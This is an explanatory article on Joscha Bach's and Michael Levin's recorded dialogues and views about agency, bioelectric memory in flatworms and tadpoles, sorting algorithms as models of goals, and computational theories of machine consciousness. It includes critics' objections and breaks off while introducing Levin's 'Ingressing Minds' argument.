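# Joscha Bach and Michael Levin on agency, collective intelligence and minds in unusual substrates

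## The two researchers and their recorded conversations

Joscha Bach is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC). Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build and repair bodies. Since 2022 they have recorded conversations about whether cells, tissues and machines can be agents and have minds. Neither thinks that minds require brains, but they disagree about computation. Bach holds that a mind is software, while Levin now argues that computation cannot fully account for minds.

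The direct record of their exchange consists of only two dialogues, one of them apparently without an open transcript, and some appearances by Levin for Bach's institute. Each man has expressed most of his views elsewhere, to other people.

### Bach and Levin

Bach came to the study of minds by trying to program them. According to Rutt's podcast interview with him, *EP 334 Worldviews*, Bach did research at Humboldt University of Berlin, the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and Intel Labs. He also created MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that models how the parts of a whole mind work together rather than a single skill such as chess. MicroPsi deals with how emotion and motivation affect thinking, and Bach wrote a book on motivated cognition, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. In *Joscha Bach*, an older Foresight Institute profile, he described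 AI as a way to understand the human mind and named agency, autonomy and motivation as his focus.

CIMC is the latest form of that project. It launched in May 2025 under Bach's direction, according to *Hikari Sorensen*, the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of a CIMC researcher. Bach had already presented it at a Foresight Institute event in 2024, however. The podcast host Jim Rutt was its chairman and is now chairman emeritus, as he tells his listeners.

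Levin trained in computer science and biology. He uses tools from computer science and the study of behavior to understand how cells solve problems together, according to the Association for Computing Machinery's profile *Michael Levin*. The practical aims are mostly medical (birth defects, regeneration, cancer), but his lab also builds small living robots and works on new forms of AI. Much of the biology concerns electricity. All cells, not only nerve and muscle cells, send and receive electrical signals, which appear to guide what cells do while a body takes shape, according to Levin's page at Tufts University.

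"I'm not a consciousness researcher," Levin wrote in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, adding that his lab mostly studies behavior visible to an outside observer. This matters when he and Bach use the same words, because Bach wants to know what consciousness is and how to build it, while Levin's evidence is about what cells and tissues do. Levin makes no strong claims about what, if anything, they feel.

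### Basic concepts

Bach told Rutt that an agent is a controller that models what the future could look like and which of those states are desirable, and that this model drives what it does. A simple thermostat responds only to the current room temperature, but a heating system that came on at five because it predicted a cold morning would be acting on a model of the future. Bach suggested that, from the agent's own point of view, the future is causing its behavior. Rutt objected that predictions of the future cause the behavior, and Bach agreed that, physically, a representation of the future has to exist in the present.

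A substrate is the physical material in which a process runs, such as neurons, other cells or silicon. Substrate independence is the claim that a thing's material is not what makes it a mind. This implies that if cells and silicon can both hold the organization a mind needs, neither is a better basis for a mind than the other. It does not imply that any material will do, because some may be unable to hold that organization.

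Functionalists think that a mind is what a system does. Computational functionalists make the stronger claim that what the system does is computation, and conclude that any sufficiently capable computer could have a mind if it ran the right processes. Bach's institute, CIMC, works from this position. Its *Foundational White Paper* describes the institute's research framework as "computationalist functionalist" and proposes to test ideas about consciousness by building systems.

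Levin's current position is roughly to accept substrate independence but reject computational functionalism. He thinks that minds may exist in many materials, but that computation does not fully explain any of them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's view is further from Bach's. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

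Morphogenesis is the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body, as when an embryo grows a hand or a salamander replaces a lost leg. Levin treats it as an example of collective intelligence, meaning problem-solving by a group that its members could not do alone. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025), a paper from Bach's institute, CIMC, takes up Levin's argument that the body's cells form a collective intelligence. Fitz then proposes that consciousness arises from communication, when many small predictive models exchange imperfect messages and settle on a shared picture. This is a research plan and not yet a result, but Levin's biology is now part of the institute's theoretical work as well as his conversations with Bach, its founder.

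### The 2022 conversation

The first dialogue took place on *Theories of Everything*, Curt Jaimungal's podcast. The Levin Lab's *Presentations* page and Tufts University's *Media* page both list its date as November 9, 2022, and its length as 1 hour 56 minutes.

No transcript seems to be openly available, but the show published a list of 23 chapters with their starting times, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the episode's title (Lifeboat Foundation's *The Global Mind, Collective Intelligence, Agency, and Morphogenesis*). The list is weak evidence because it shows what came up and for roughly how long, but not who argued what. Whoever wrote the chapter titles may also have put a point more sharply than the speakers did.

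Judging by the chapters, Bach and Levin start with each other's work, then discuss the cell as a kind of neuron and software as a "control pattern". They spend much of the next half hour on academic life, including the merits of podcasts. Just before minute 39 they turn to memory, which they discuss for about twenty minutes. The topics include memory outside the brain, engrams (the physical traces that store memories), the transfer of memories between species, and Weismann's barrier, the principle that changes in the body's ordinary cells do not reach eggs and sperm and so do not pass to offspring.

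The longest stretch, about 23 minutes, begins just before the one-hour mark and concerns competence, which one chapter title presents as the largest insight of both men. In Levin's work the word means, roughly, the ability of a part such as a cell to do its job without detailed instructions. The stretch includes a chapter on virtualization for unreliable hardware. In computing, virtualization means running software on a simulated machine, so the software doesn't depend on the particular hardware underneath. The subject would naturally interest both a computer scientist and a biologist, since a body keeps working as its cells die.

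Only one chapter title points to a possible dispute. It refers to Bach's "issues with goals" and to arguments for and against teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. That chapter lasts five minutes, and the next is about the goals of planarians, flatworms that Levin experiments on and that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. The titles and their order are not enough to show that Levin was using planarians to answer doubts raised by Bach.

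Toward the end, the two spend about 13 minutes on how each might apply the other's work. The final chapter, only a few minutes long, is about what general intelligence in cells would require.

### The lab visit and the 2024 conversation

Bach visited Levin's lab at some point before their second dialogue. No recording of the visit seems to be public, but at the start of that dialogue Levin recalls that they discussed error-correcting codes and whether particles have anything like the beginnings of cognition.

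He wanted to ask Chris Fields, who works across physics and biology, about both subjects. The three talked for about an hour, and the Levin Lab's *Conversations and Guests* page lists the session under June 3, 2024. The date may not be exact, since the same page gives two different dates for another conversation in the series.

This time there is a transcript, on the page for Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, an episode of Levin's own podcast. Software produced it, and the page carries a warning about mistakes in wording and in who is speaking. For example, where Levin talks about stored memories, the text has "n-gram", a term from language modeling, when he must have said "engram". The general argument is easy to follow, but it would be unwise to rely much on any single word.

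Bach opened with error correction, in which a message carries spare information so that the receiver can repair damage to it. Fields later gave the simplest case, which is to send three bits instead of one. Bach applies the idea to anything that lasts. When a hand moves through bathwater, most of the waves die away, but sometimes a vortex forms and lasts because it keeps moving the same information around the same small volume. He suspects that particles persist in a similar way. Molecules can also spring back when something squeezes them. Cells, which Bach called "controllers for future states", model what may happen and so stay intact through much more complicated circumstances. He sees the same principles of control at work in organisms and societies.

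Fields heard in this a version of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea that a system can persist only if it keeps acting to maintain the boundary between itself and everything else. Bach replied that the boundary that counts is in time, because a living thing has to write itself into the future. Fields agreed and said he had not meant a boundary in ordinary space either.

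About half an hour in, Levin asked what is probably the best question of the session, whether error correction presupposes a difference between an error and a non-error. He pointed out that chemistry doesn't make mistakes but development does, such as birth defects, and that these count as mistakes only against some goal or expectation. Fields answered that an error is a mismatch between what a system sees and what it expects to see, given its communication with other systems. Bach talked instead about patterns that stay the same while their parts change. He said that a mind can recruit other neurons when some fail, and that nobody who cares about a piece of software cares how many transistors run it. This explains what persists, but it doesn't quite answer Levin's question about what would make a change an error.

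The speakers discussed consciousness early and again near the end. Bach suspects that it works to increase coherence, the degree to which the models inside a mind do not contradict one another, and that this differs from reducing prediction error. Fields asked whether there was any operational difference. Bach replied that large language models, which learn by reducing prediction error, become almost coherent only after training on the entire internet. Fields answered that people are not always coherent either. Bach later conceded that he had no tested formal definition of coherence, so Fields's question remained open. Levin liked the emphasis on making sense of things and connected it to memory. He said that a butterfly keeps memories from its life as a caterpillar even though its brain has been rebuilt, but that it has to reinterpret them for its new body because they are useless to it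 as they stand.

Their approaches differed most clearly when Levin asked how far down agency goes. Bach thought that the lowest level was mechanical, and that intelligence needs stable particles that can link into more complicated structures. The cell was the smallest candidate he could name, though perhaps not the simplest. Because a cell is so complicated, he could imagine a storm system on Jupiter becoming intelligent before the first cell did. To test whether a storm was intelligent, he would simulate it from physical first principles and see whether the real storm departed from the simulation in ways that only memory and models of the future could explain.

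Levin was more interested in systems that fit on a laboratory bench. He described droplets made of just three chemicals that move around a maze and join into larger structures, and simple sorting algorithms that move away from a goal to do better later. He thought observation alone would not settle such cases, and that researchers would have to disturb the systems and see how they respond. The field has not yet agreed on what to look for. Fields was cautious about both extremes of size, because nobody can observe what particles do at their own scale and it is unclear how anyone would recognize a very large mind.

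### Levin at Bach's institute, and what the record leaves out

The later contacts were through CIMC. The Levin Lab's *Presentations* page lists a 19-minute recording for the institute dated May 30, 2025, but it is unclear from the page whether Bach takes part. On May 30, 2026, Levin gave a 20-minute talk at the institute's conference in Berkeley, titled "Unconventional Embodiments of Mind as Model Systems for Consciousness Studies".

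The conference ran from May 29 to 31, 2026. On CIMC's event page, *MC0001*, the organizers called it the first coordinated conference on how to construct artificial conscious systems "under a computational paradigm", with tracks on theory, technical implementation, ethics and governance, and art and culture. Levin does not fully share the computational assumption on which the conference was based. His talk there is evidence of continuing contact with Bach, but it was not a dialogue between them.

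Other joint recordings may exist, because the lab's page of working conversations, which includes the 2024 session, is only a selection from a longer list. The lab's list of interviews runs to March 2026 and includes Bach only once, for the 2022 podcast.

Both dialogues leave out alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. No chapter title from 2022 mentions it, and the 2024 transcript contains no discussion of it, although language models come up several times and Bach looks forward to much faster substrates for consciousness. Any comparison of the two men's views on alignment is therefore an outsider's reconstruction from statements each has made separately.

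Bach and Levin both explain a cell or an organism by the control it exerts and the information it processes rather than by its chemistry, and both expect to find minds outside brains. Bach puts the lower limit for minds somewhere above the particle, with the cell as his smallest example, while Levin puts it lower. According to Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary Levin verified in July 2026, cognition comes in degrees and reaches at least as far down as networks of chemicals.

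## Levin's case that cells and tissues pursue goals

Levin deliberately uses the word "goal" in a broad sense. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) defines a goal as any end state that a system can still reach, at least some of the time, when obstacles get in its way. The system need not know that it has a goal. By this definition, the cells in a salamander's stump have a goal if they can regrow the leg after different injuries and stop when it is complete.

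Levin's evidence comes from bodies that repair unusual damage and from experiments in which his lab changed what an animal regrows without changing its DNA. Both depend on how ordinary cells use electricity.

### How a bioelectric network holds a pattern

Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Proteins called ion channels set this resting voltage by letting particular charged atoms through, and in most cells the inside is negative. Biologists call a cell depolarized when its inside becomes less negative.

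Gap junctions are channels that connect the insides of neighboring cells. They let ions pass through, so a change of voltage in one cell can spread to others. If a drug blocks the junctions, the tissue divides into smaller areas, each with its own voltage.

Some ion channels open or close in response to voltage, which they also help to set. Because of this feedback loop, a brief disturbance can push cells into a new electrical state that persists after the disturbance ends. Levin's *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) treats this lasting state as memory, and as well suited to storing a set point, the value that a self-correcting system works to maintain, such as the temperature set on a thermostat.

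The voltage pattern then affects which genes the cells use. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) tested this in planarian flatworms in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They let cut worms regenerate for two days, by which time a gene typical of tails was active at the rear wound. They then blocked the gap junctions for three days. By the fifth day, the gene's activity had disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in another three, but it continued in all ten untreated worms. The groups were small, and the steps between voltage and gene activity are still partly unknown, but the order of events suggests that the electrical state can override a genetic program already under way.

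Levin calls such networks "cognitive glue" because he thinks they bind many cells into one larger agent with goals that no single cell has. His example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. No single cell both touched the lever and got the treat, so the association belongs to the rat as a whole. An electrical network joins the cells into a rat that can learn. Levin thinks similar networks did this job in bodies long before there were brains. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, a 2022 paper he co-wrote, single-celled ancestors already had ion channels and the machinery for neurotransmitters. But these parts may not have done the same work then as they do in a brain, so the experiments matter.

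### Flatworms that regrow two heads

The main experiment by Durant and colleagues used a clonal strain of the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. They cut off each worm's head and tail, kept the middle piece for about three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then moved it to spring water. After three weeks, 25% of the 593 fragments had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the remaining 3% or so had irregular shapes and no eyes.

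Octanol washes out of the worms within a day and does not cause mutations. Even so, when the researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms and left the middle pieces in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They could repeat this for months, until the worms were too small to cut.

The worms that looked normal could still carry a change that showed only after another injury. Biologists would usually assume that the treatment had missed these worms. The team cut 155 of them again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the first operation, and 23% grew two heads, which untreated fragments of that size never do.

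To find the change, the researchers then compared the normal-looking worms with untreated ones. The two groups matched in several genes typical of heads or tails and in the distribution of their stem cells, but differed in voltage. In worms that later grew two heads, a dye showed that the tail had been depolarized, as a head normally is. The dye reveals only the outermost layers of cells, so nobody knows how deep the pattern goes.

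The team could also reverse the change, which is their strongest evidence that the correlation isn't just a side effect. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that makes the cells more negative inside. Of these, 34% grew a single head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all 102 controls stayed two-headed. Among normal-looking worms, the same drug reduced the share that grew two heads to 1%.

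It is less clear what the worms had stored. The paper describes an altered body plan held in the voltage pattern. That fits the two-headed worms, which regrow two heads every time, but it fits the normal-looking ones less well. About a quarter of those grew two heads at each cutting, a second dose of octanol didn't change that proportion, and two neighboring pieces of one treated worm could turn out differently. The paper, co-written by Chris Fields, the third speaker in the 2024 conversation, uses a mathematical model to explain this as the breakdown of a memory that normally suppresses chance outcomes. If that is right, these worms had lost whatever reliably fixed the number of heads at one, rather than acquired a new goal of growing two.

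Voltage is also probably only part of the mechanism. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, later modeled the same kind of regeneration in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019). Their model could reproduce the worms' body plans only if something carried morphogens, chemicals whose concentration guides development, in a particular direction through the body.

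In another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, temporarily blocking gap junctions with octanol after decapitation led some animals to grow heads shaped like those of three other species, according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015). The brain's shape and the arrangement of stem cells also changed, without any change to the genome.

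### Tadpoles with scrambled faces

Levin's lab changed the outcome in the worms, but in the "Picasso tadpole" experiments the researchers changed the starting point instead, by scrambling the tadpoles' faces, and the outcome stayed much the same. A tadpole's eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move a good deal to form a frog's face. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole with a scrambled face would become a frog with a scrambled face.

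In 2012 Vandenberg and colleagues deformed the faces of *Xenopus laevis* tadpoles by disabling a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Some of the defects corrected themselves. Levin's 2023 paper *Bioelectric networks* describes the organs as taking new paths and covering different distances as needed until they form a normal frog face. He often describes this as happening while the tadpole turns into a frog, but the correction Vandenberg's team measured came before metamorphosis.

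The ability has limits. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, deformed tadpole faces with two drugs and measured the same landmarks at an early and a later stage. After thioridazine, eye shape and mouth angle became normal, though some jaw cartilage remained slightly abnormal. After ivermectin, the defects persisted or got worse, and one cartilage of the lower jaw deteriorated in every animal. Earlier researchers had assumed that tadpoles could begin to repair any facial defect except a missing structure.

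This result exposes a weakness in the argument for goals. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, and according to *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review from Levin's lab, it can also produce two-headed worms. A defender of Levin could therefore suggest that the drug changed the tadpoles' target, or that it only damaged their means of reaching it. Either might be true, but if a successful repair shows that a goal exists and a failed one shows that the goal has changed, no result could count against the theory. Researchers need a way to identify the target independently of what the animal builds. The worm studies come closer to this, because researchers measured a voltage pattern before the cut and could then alter it, but nobody seems to have done the same for the tadpole's face.

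### The size of a goal, and what memories are for

Levin uses what he calls the cognitive light cone to compare agents as different as a cell and a person. In physics, a light cone contains the events that a given event can affect or that can affect it. Levin's version is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal an agent can pursue. It doesn't depend on how far the agent can see or how much it happens to disturb. A cell that keeps its own chemistry steady has a tiny cone. Cells that rebuild a leg together pursue a goal far larger than any of them, over weeks. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* suggests that the boundary for humans may extend to the whole planet.

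In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin also treats the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as adjustable, within limits set by the hardware. When cells join an electrical network, the "self" whose goals they serve gets bigger. The measure does not depend on what an agent is made of, which makes it useful for comparing animals with machines. However, it can rank goals only after someone has established that they exist, so it is not evidence that tissues have them.

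A goal that extends over months needs some kind of memory. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of deer antlers, which fall off and regrow every year. If a branch is injured one year, an extra point may grow at the same place in later years. Some record of the injury's location must remain in the deer after the antler is shed, and Levin thinks cells in the scalp keep it.

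In the 2024 conversation on Thoughtforms Life, however, Levin described a stored memory, or engram, as a highly compressed trace that has lost most of its context, rather than as a recording. Whoever inherits the trace has to expand it, which takes some invention, because what matters is what it can do for its owner now. This is why he is interested in the butterfly with a caterpillar's memories. The butterfly has a hard body, flies and eats different food, so little that a soft, crawling animal learned would apply to it directly. Fields thought the same was true of perception, since a cell with an activated receptor has no use for the history of the signal and only has to do something appropriate next.

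A memory that survives metamorphosis shows that something carried the information through, but not that it was reinterpreted. To show reinterpretation, researchers would need to find the adult using the information in a way the caterpillar could not have. Levin did not cite such a finding in the conversation.

### Sorting algorithms

Zhang and colleagues studied a system with no hidden parts, because a skeptic can always say that undiscovered machinery explains the flexibility of living cells. They used three textbook methods for sorting a row of numbers (bubble, insertion and selection sort) as a crude model of a body putting its organs in order from head to tail.

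Normally one program controls the whole row, but in this study each number was a "cell" that ran its own copy of the rules. In the bubble version, a cell compares itself with each neighbor and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. Rows of 100 cells still sorted themselves. When the researchers "froze" some cells, so that they failed to move when the rules required it, the rows ended up with fewer errors than the conventional programs did.

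The result that Levin mentioned to Bach concerns delayed gratification, which here means moving away from a goal temporarily in order to get closer later. The researchers tracked "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the neighbor on their left. Whenever it dipped and recovered, they calculated

D = (later gain − loss) / loss

so that a score of 0.24 means that the gain exceeded the loss by 24%. Something that wanders at random will also retreat at times, so they checked whether the score rose when there were obstacles to get around. In the cell-by-cell bubble sort it went from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. In insertion sort it went from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

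These dips may be due more to how sortedness is measured than to the algorithms. Bubble and insertion sort only swap neighbors that are in the wrong order. Take the row 2, 4, 1, 3, in which two of the three neighboring pairs are in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one neighboring pair in order, so sortedness has fallen. But if one counts every pair in the row, not just neighbors, the number in the wrong order has dropped from three to two. By this count every swap is progress, even when some cells are frozen. This matters beyond the one study because Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, also treats delayed gratification as the mark of goal-directed behavior.

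The study also found, unexpectedly, that when cells in the same row followed different algorithms, those with the same algorithm tended to gather together partway through sorting, although no cell could detect which algorithm its neighbors were using. In the mix of insertion and selection sort, the share of cells next to their own kind peaked at 0.69, against 0.57 in a control where cells were labeled as two kinds but all ran the same algorithm. The study's own data suggest a fairly ordinary explanation, that some algorithms get their cells into position faster than others.

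The study includes the caveat that "there is no magic here, of course," but it shows that short, fully known programs can behave in ways that their code doesn't mention and that programmers hadn't thought to look for. It is a weaker guide to goals in tissues, because it describes growing tissue as a system that detects and reduces its errors, while the sorting cells never check whether the row as a whole is improving. The cells would also fail Bach's test for an agent, since they have no model of the future. When Levin brought up the study in 2024, Fields replied that ideally one would want to see a system change its own environment for its future benefit.

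### Whether repair is evidence of a goal

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side, but few people would say it has a goal. Levin's examples are stronger because the tadpole's organs seem to reach the same arrangement by different routes, and because a temporary treatment changed the worms' end state without changing their genome. This is good evidence for something like a set point. The dispute is over whether words such as "goal", "memory" and "agent" add anything to a description of the mechanism.

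In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that cells and tissues don't pursue goals. They reject as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology the claim that all organisms, with or without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their subtitle, they call agency "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) that agency is a psychological concept for talking about human behavior, and that extending it to all of life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

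The science writer Philip Ball objects in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the critics chose too broad a target, though he agrees that claims as bold as the ones they attack would need strong proof. Their claim about mechanism is not a fair summary of the sorting paper. Levin and his co-authors accept there that physics can explain such behavior after the fact, but argue that predicting and using it often takes other concepts. The critics' charge that agency has produced no research program doesn't depend on the claim about mechanism, and is harder for Levin to answer.

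Other critics focus on particular words. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) reports the objection that nobody has conclusively shown that "learning" or "memory" in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study under those names. Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, examines how the flatworm became a model of information processing. Researchers began with what they knew about brains, noticed similar structures in other tissues and inferred similar functions. Rorot thinks this is a reasonable way to start, but warns of circularity. If researchers took the idea that tissues process information from neuroscience, they can't use the worm as independent support for that idea about brains. But he credits Levin's lab with intervening directly in the worms, which can provide independent support.

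In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a more practical view. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they may leave things out.

Levin's answer is also practical. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, want researchers to judge talk of goals by whether it can be tested and helps them discover new capabilities, rather than by prior commitments about what words mean. The sorting paper adds that seeing too much agency in a system wastes effort, while seeing too little means missing medical treatments and perhaps mistreating something that deserves better.

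By that standard, the flatworm work supports Levin's case fairly well, though not decisively. The biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan had suggested generations earlier that electricity sets the direction of regeneration, and he didn't need the idea of goals to do so. But other laboratories had been dismissing the normal-looking worms as failures of the treatment, and the group that thought to cut them again was looking for a stored pattern. A biologist with no interest in goals could have done the same experiment, but apparently none had.

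A better test would be a prediction that follows from Levin's approach but not from its rivals. The sorting study may contain one. Nobody knows what a flatworm would grow if researchers mixed stem cells from two species with differently shaped heads in its body. Based on the clustering in their mixed rows, Zhang and colleagues predict patches of tissue, each with the identity of one species, even if the cells have no special molecules for sticking to their own kind.

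## Bach's case that minds are software, and where Levin disagrees

Levin's argument starts with what tissues do after an injury, while Bach starts with the more general question of why anything keeps its form and gets to minds several steps later.

### From particles to cells

In the 2024 conversation on Thoughtforms Life, Bach describes lasting patterns at successive levels, from particles through molecules and cells to organisms and societies. At the lowest level, patterns last without anything aiming to preserve them, like the vortex in bathwater. He distinguishes sound from heat, which also consists of moving molecules, because a sound wave preserves information as it travels. He suspects that thoughts also preserve information, as waves of activity stable enough for a brain to compute with.

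Bach argues that particles and molecules respond only to their present state, and that cells are the first level of organization to model the future. He relies on the good regulator theorem, a result about control systems, which he takes to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Cells also use energy differences in their surroundings to run controlled chemical reactions, which outcompete uncontrolled ones.

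Levin asked what an error is relative to, which is hard to answer for the lower steps. Bach had answered in terms of lasting patterns, and added that these exist because they compress the world into a form simple enough to control. Fields pointed out that spare bits help only if sender and receiver have already agreed on what question the bits answer. That works for a cell, whose model gives it expectations, but not for a vortex, which has none. So "error correction" seems to have two meanings here. In the lower steps, it means only that some patterns outlast others. From the cell upward, it means that a system can compare what happens with what it needs, and only this meaning covers Levin's example of birth defects.

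### Why Bach calls a mind software

Bach uses "software" to mean a causal pattern that does not depend on the particular parts that run it, whether transistors or neurons. In organism.earth's *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025), an interview with Jack Roycroft-Sherry, he insisted that a living thing's organization is "literally the same thing" as software, not just analogous to it.

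Bach applies the idea to whole bodies. Every cell can send conditional messages to its neighbors, and in principle enough such cells could compute anything a computer can. In his view, an organism is the way its cells are organized, not the cells themselves. When a body dies, some cells live on for a while, but the organization that made them act as one is gone.

Bach's favorite comparison is money. Its substrate has been coins, paper and bank computers, and computers could run a stock market regardless of what people believed about it. Someone who looked only at the atoms in a coin would never find money, but nobody can explain a modern society without it. Bach told Rutt that for a computer scientist, being real means being implemented, or existing as a pattern that has effects in the physical world.

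Bach calls this position "cyber animism", partly as a joke. It began when someone told him that Japanese animists believe everything is alive and conscious. He thought this had to be a mistranslation, because people in Japan surely know that a patient under anesthesia is not conscious. He now thinks that "spirit" is an older word for software that organizes itself and can act as an agent. In his view, living things differ from dead ones because they run such software, and this is consistent with the laws of physics.

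Bach himself says that a mind is not much like the software on a laptop. People write ordinary programs from beginning to end for hardware that hardly ever fails. Neurons get tired, get sick and die, so a mind needs several layers of error correction. It also has to grow, as a tree grows from a seed, and the genome provides hints, rather than a blueprint, for building a brain.

The replacement of parts is weaker evidence than Bach needs. When a brain loses a neuron, it recruits another, which shows that no particular cell is essential but not that silicon could replace neurons. Money is a better example of a change of material, since it has moved from metal to computers. But this example supports Bach's case about consciousness only if one already thinks that experience is the same sort of thing as money.

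### Consciousness as a government

Self-organizing software has a problem that a laptop's programs do not, because its parts have their own interests. Bach's solution is a kind of government that trains the parts to speak the same language, share a system of rewards and work toward the same goals, until they behave as one agent. He suspects that consciousness does this in a brain, and calls it a "colonizing" operator because it spreads through a somewhat chaotic material and imposes order. A government tends to spread until it meets another with shorter lines of communication, so a territory usually has only one. Bach thinks the same applies to brains, and that communication between two brains is too slow for one consciousness to take over both.

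This makes consciousness a way of learning and deciding that some actions don't require. A sleepwalker may open the fridge and make dinner but can't explain why. Bach compares this to trains, which can run without a government but may need one to get built. He told Rutt that driverless Waymo taxis can do without consciousness because training has already forced their internal representations to agree. A brain has to reach agreement among billions of neurons while it is running.

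The government produces coherence, for which Bach had no tested formalization in 2024. Informally, he described it as having as many statements as possible in working memory that can all be true at once. This can't be enough for consciousness, because ordinary scheduling programs also search for the arrangement that breaks the fewest rules, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. CIMC also requires the system to perceive that it is perceiving, which the institute calls second-order perception, and to develop by organizing itself. In *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee list much the same conditions in discussing a related hypothesis about human consciousness, and look for common ground with a separate theory of consciousness.

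### The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis and Fitz's test

The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis is the institute's proposal that computers with enough resources can be conscious if they organize themselves in the right way. According to Fitz, Bach rejects any behavioral test of this because he sees consciousness as a way of organizing a mind, not a way of behaving. Researchers would have to look inside the system to see whether it perceives its own perceiving and whether this makes its models more coherent.

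Fitz's paper of November 2025 proposes a small artificial world for the purpose. The bottom layer is a grid such as Conway's Game of Life, in which the next color of each square, black or white, depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. These rules can produce lasting shapes that travel across the grid. Above the grid are many small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, and each one predicts its own patch. In the simplest version a patch is a single square, and every prediction earns a penalty:

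penalty = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here s is 1 if the square turns white and 0 if it turns black, and p is the probability the network gave to white. If p is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 when the square turns white and 2.3 when it turns black.

Next, the networks exchange messages. Let x be one network's internal state, m the message it sends, and r what the receiver reconstructs from the message. The networks learn to

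maximize I(x; r) while keeping I(x; m) ≤ κ

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. The receiver should learn as much as possible about the sender, but the message can carry only κ bits. Fitz thinks this limit is essential. Networks with full access to one another would just synchronize, while networks with narrow channels have to work out what the others mean, and so have to model them. Since each network is also part of what the others are modeling, the group may come to share a model of itself.

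Fitz proposes four measurements to detect such a model: how much the parts depend on each other, what share of predictions concern other predictions, how long internal states persist, and whether changes in the representations alter what the system does. A fifth measure uses topology, the mathematics of shape, to find "holes", where networks can interpret each other in pairs but not as a group. Fitz treats fewer holes as a sign of more consciousness.

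In the single-square version, the networks don't need to model each other. If every network reports the color of its square, which takes one bit, its neighbors can predict their own squares perfectly. Modeling others would become useful only with a tighter limit or a harder task, and Fitz intends to extend the minimal version. A stable self-model would show that the group represents itself. Many functionalists might accept that as consciousness, but the measurements alone give other people no reason to.

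The paper reports no experiment, and no results from the proposed simulation seem to be public yet.

### Where agency begins

Bach's smallest example of an agent was the cell, and he thought intelligence was probably impossible below the level of atoms and molecules. Fields largely agreed but allowed that a bounded set of linked chemical pathways might be enough.

Levin's three-chemical droplets are much simpler than a cell. Their maker told him the chemicals were basically the first ones he had taken off the shelf, so Levin guesses that such behavior may be fairly common. Levin also described a system that constantly gives off a substance that repels it. When the system gets stuck in a dead end of a maze, the substance builds up and drives it out.

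By Bach's definition this system is not an agent, because nothing in it represents where it could go. The repellent only records where it has been. The system might still have a goal under Levin's broader definition, as might his lab's sorting algorithms. To this extent, Bach and Levin are using the same words for different things.

Bach and Levin disagree about consciousness itself, not just about how to use the word. Bach told Rutt that a bacterium is probably not conscious, though he called himself agnostic. He also said that consciousness is almost binary, like pregnancy. Levin thinks that it "goes all the way down" and comes in different kinds and amounts. He takes seriously the idea that a liver has some. He points out that you don't feel your liver being conscious, but you don't feel other people being conscious either.

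Bach has two objections to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. He wasn't discussing Levin, but they also count against Levin's view. The first is that physicists can define a particle's mass or momentum, but nobody has formally defined what its consciousness would be. The second is that consciousness seems to run at about the speed neurons communicate, far slower than particles interact, and disappears if the brain is crushed. Levin could answer that crushing a brain cuts off one mind's access to the world and is little evidence about other minds. But if so, brain damage is no longer evidence for either side.

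### Whether computation is enough

Levin's larger disagreement with Bach's position appeared in print in September 2026, in *Ingressing Minds*. Levin (2026) argues that traditional computationalist views of living and thinking systems are insufficient. He starts from engineered organisms, which have never existed before, so natural selection cannot have shaped their overall form and behavior. To explain where those properties come from, he proposes that bodies express patterns from a structured, non-physical space. He calls the entry of such a pattern into the physical world "ingression."

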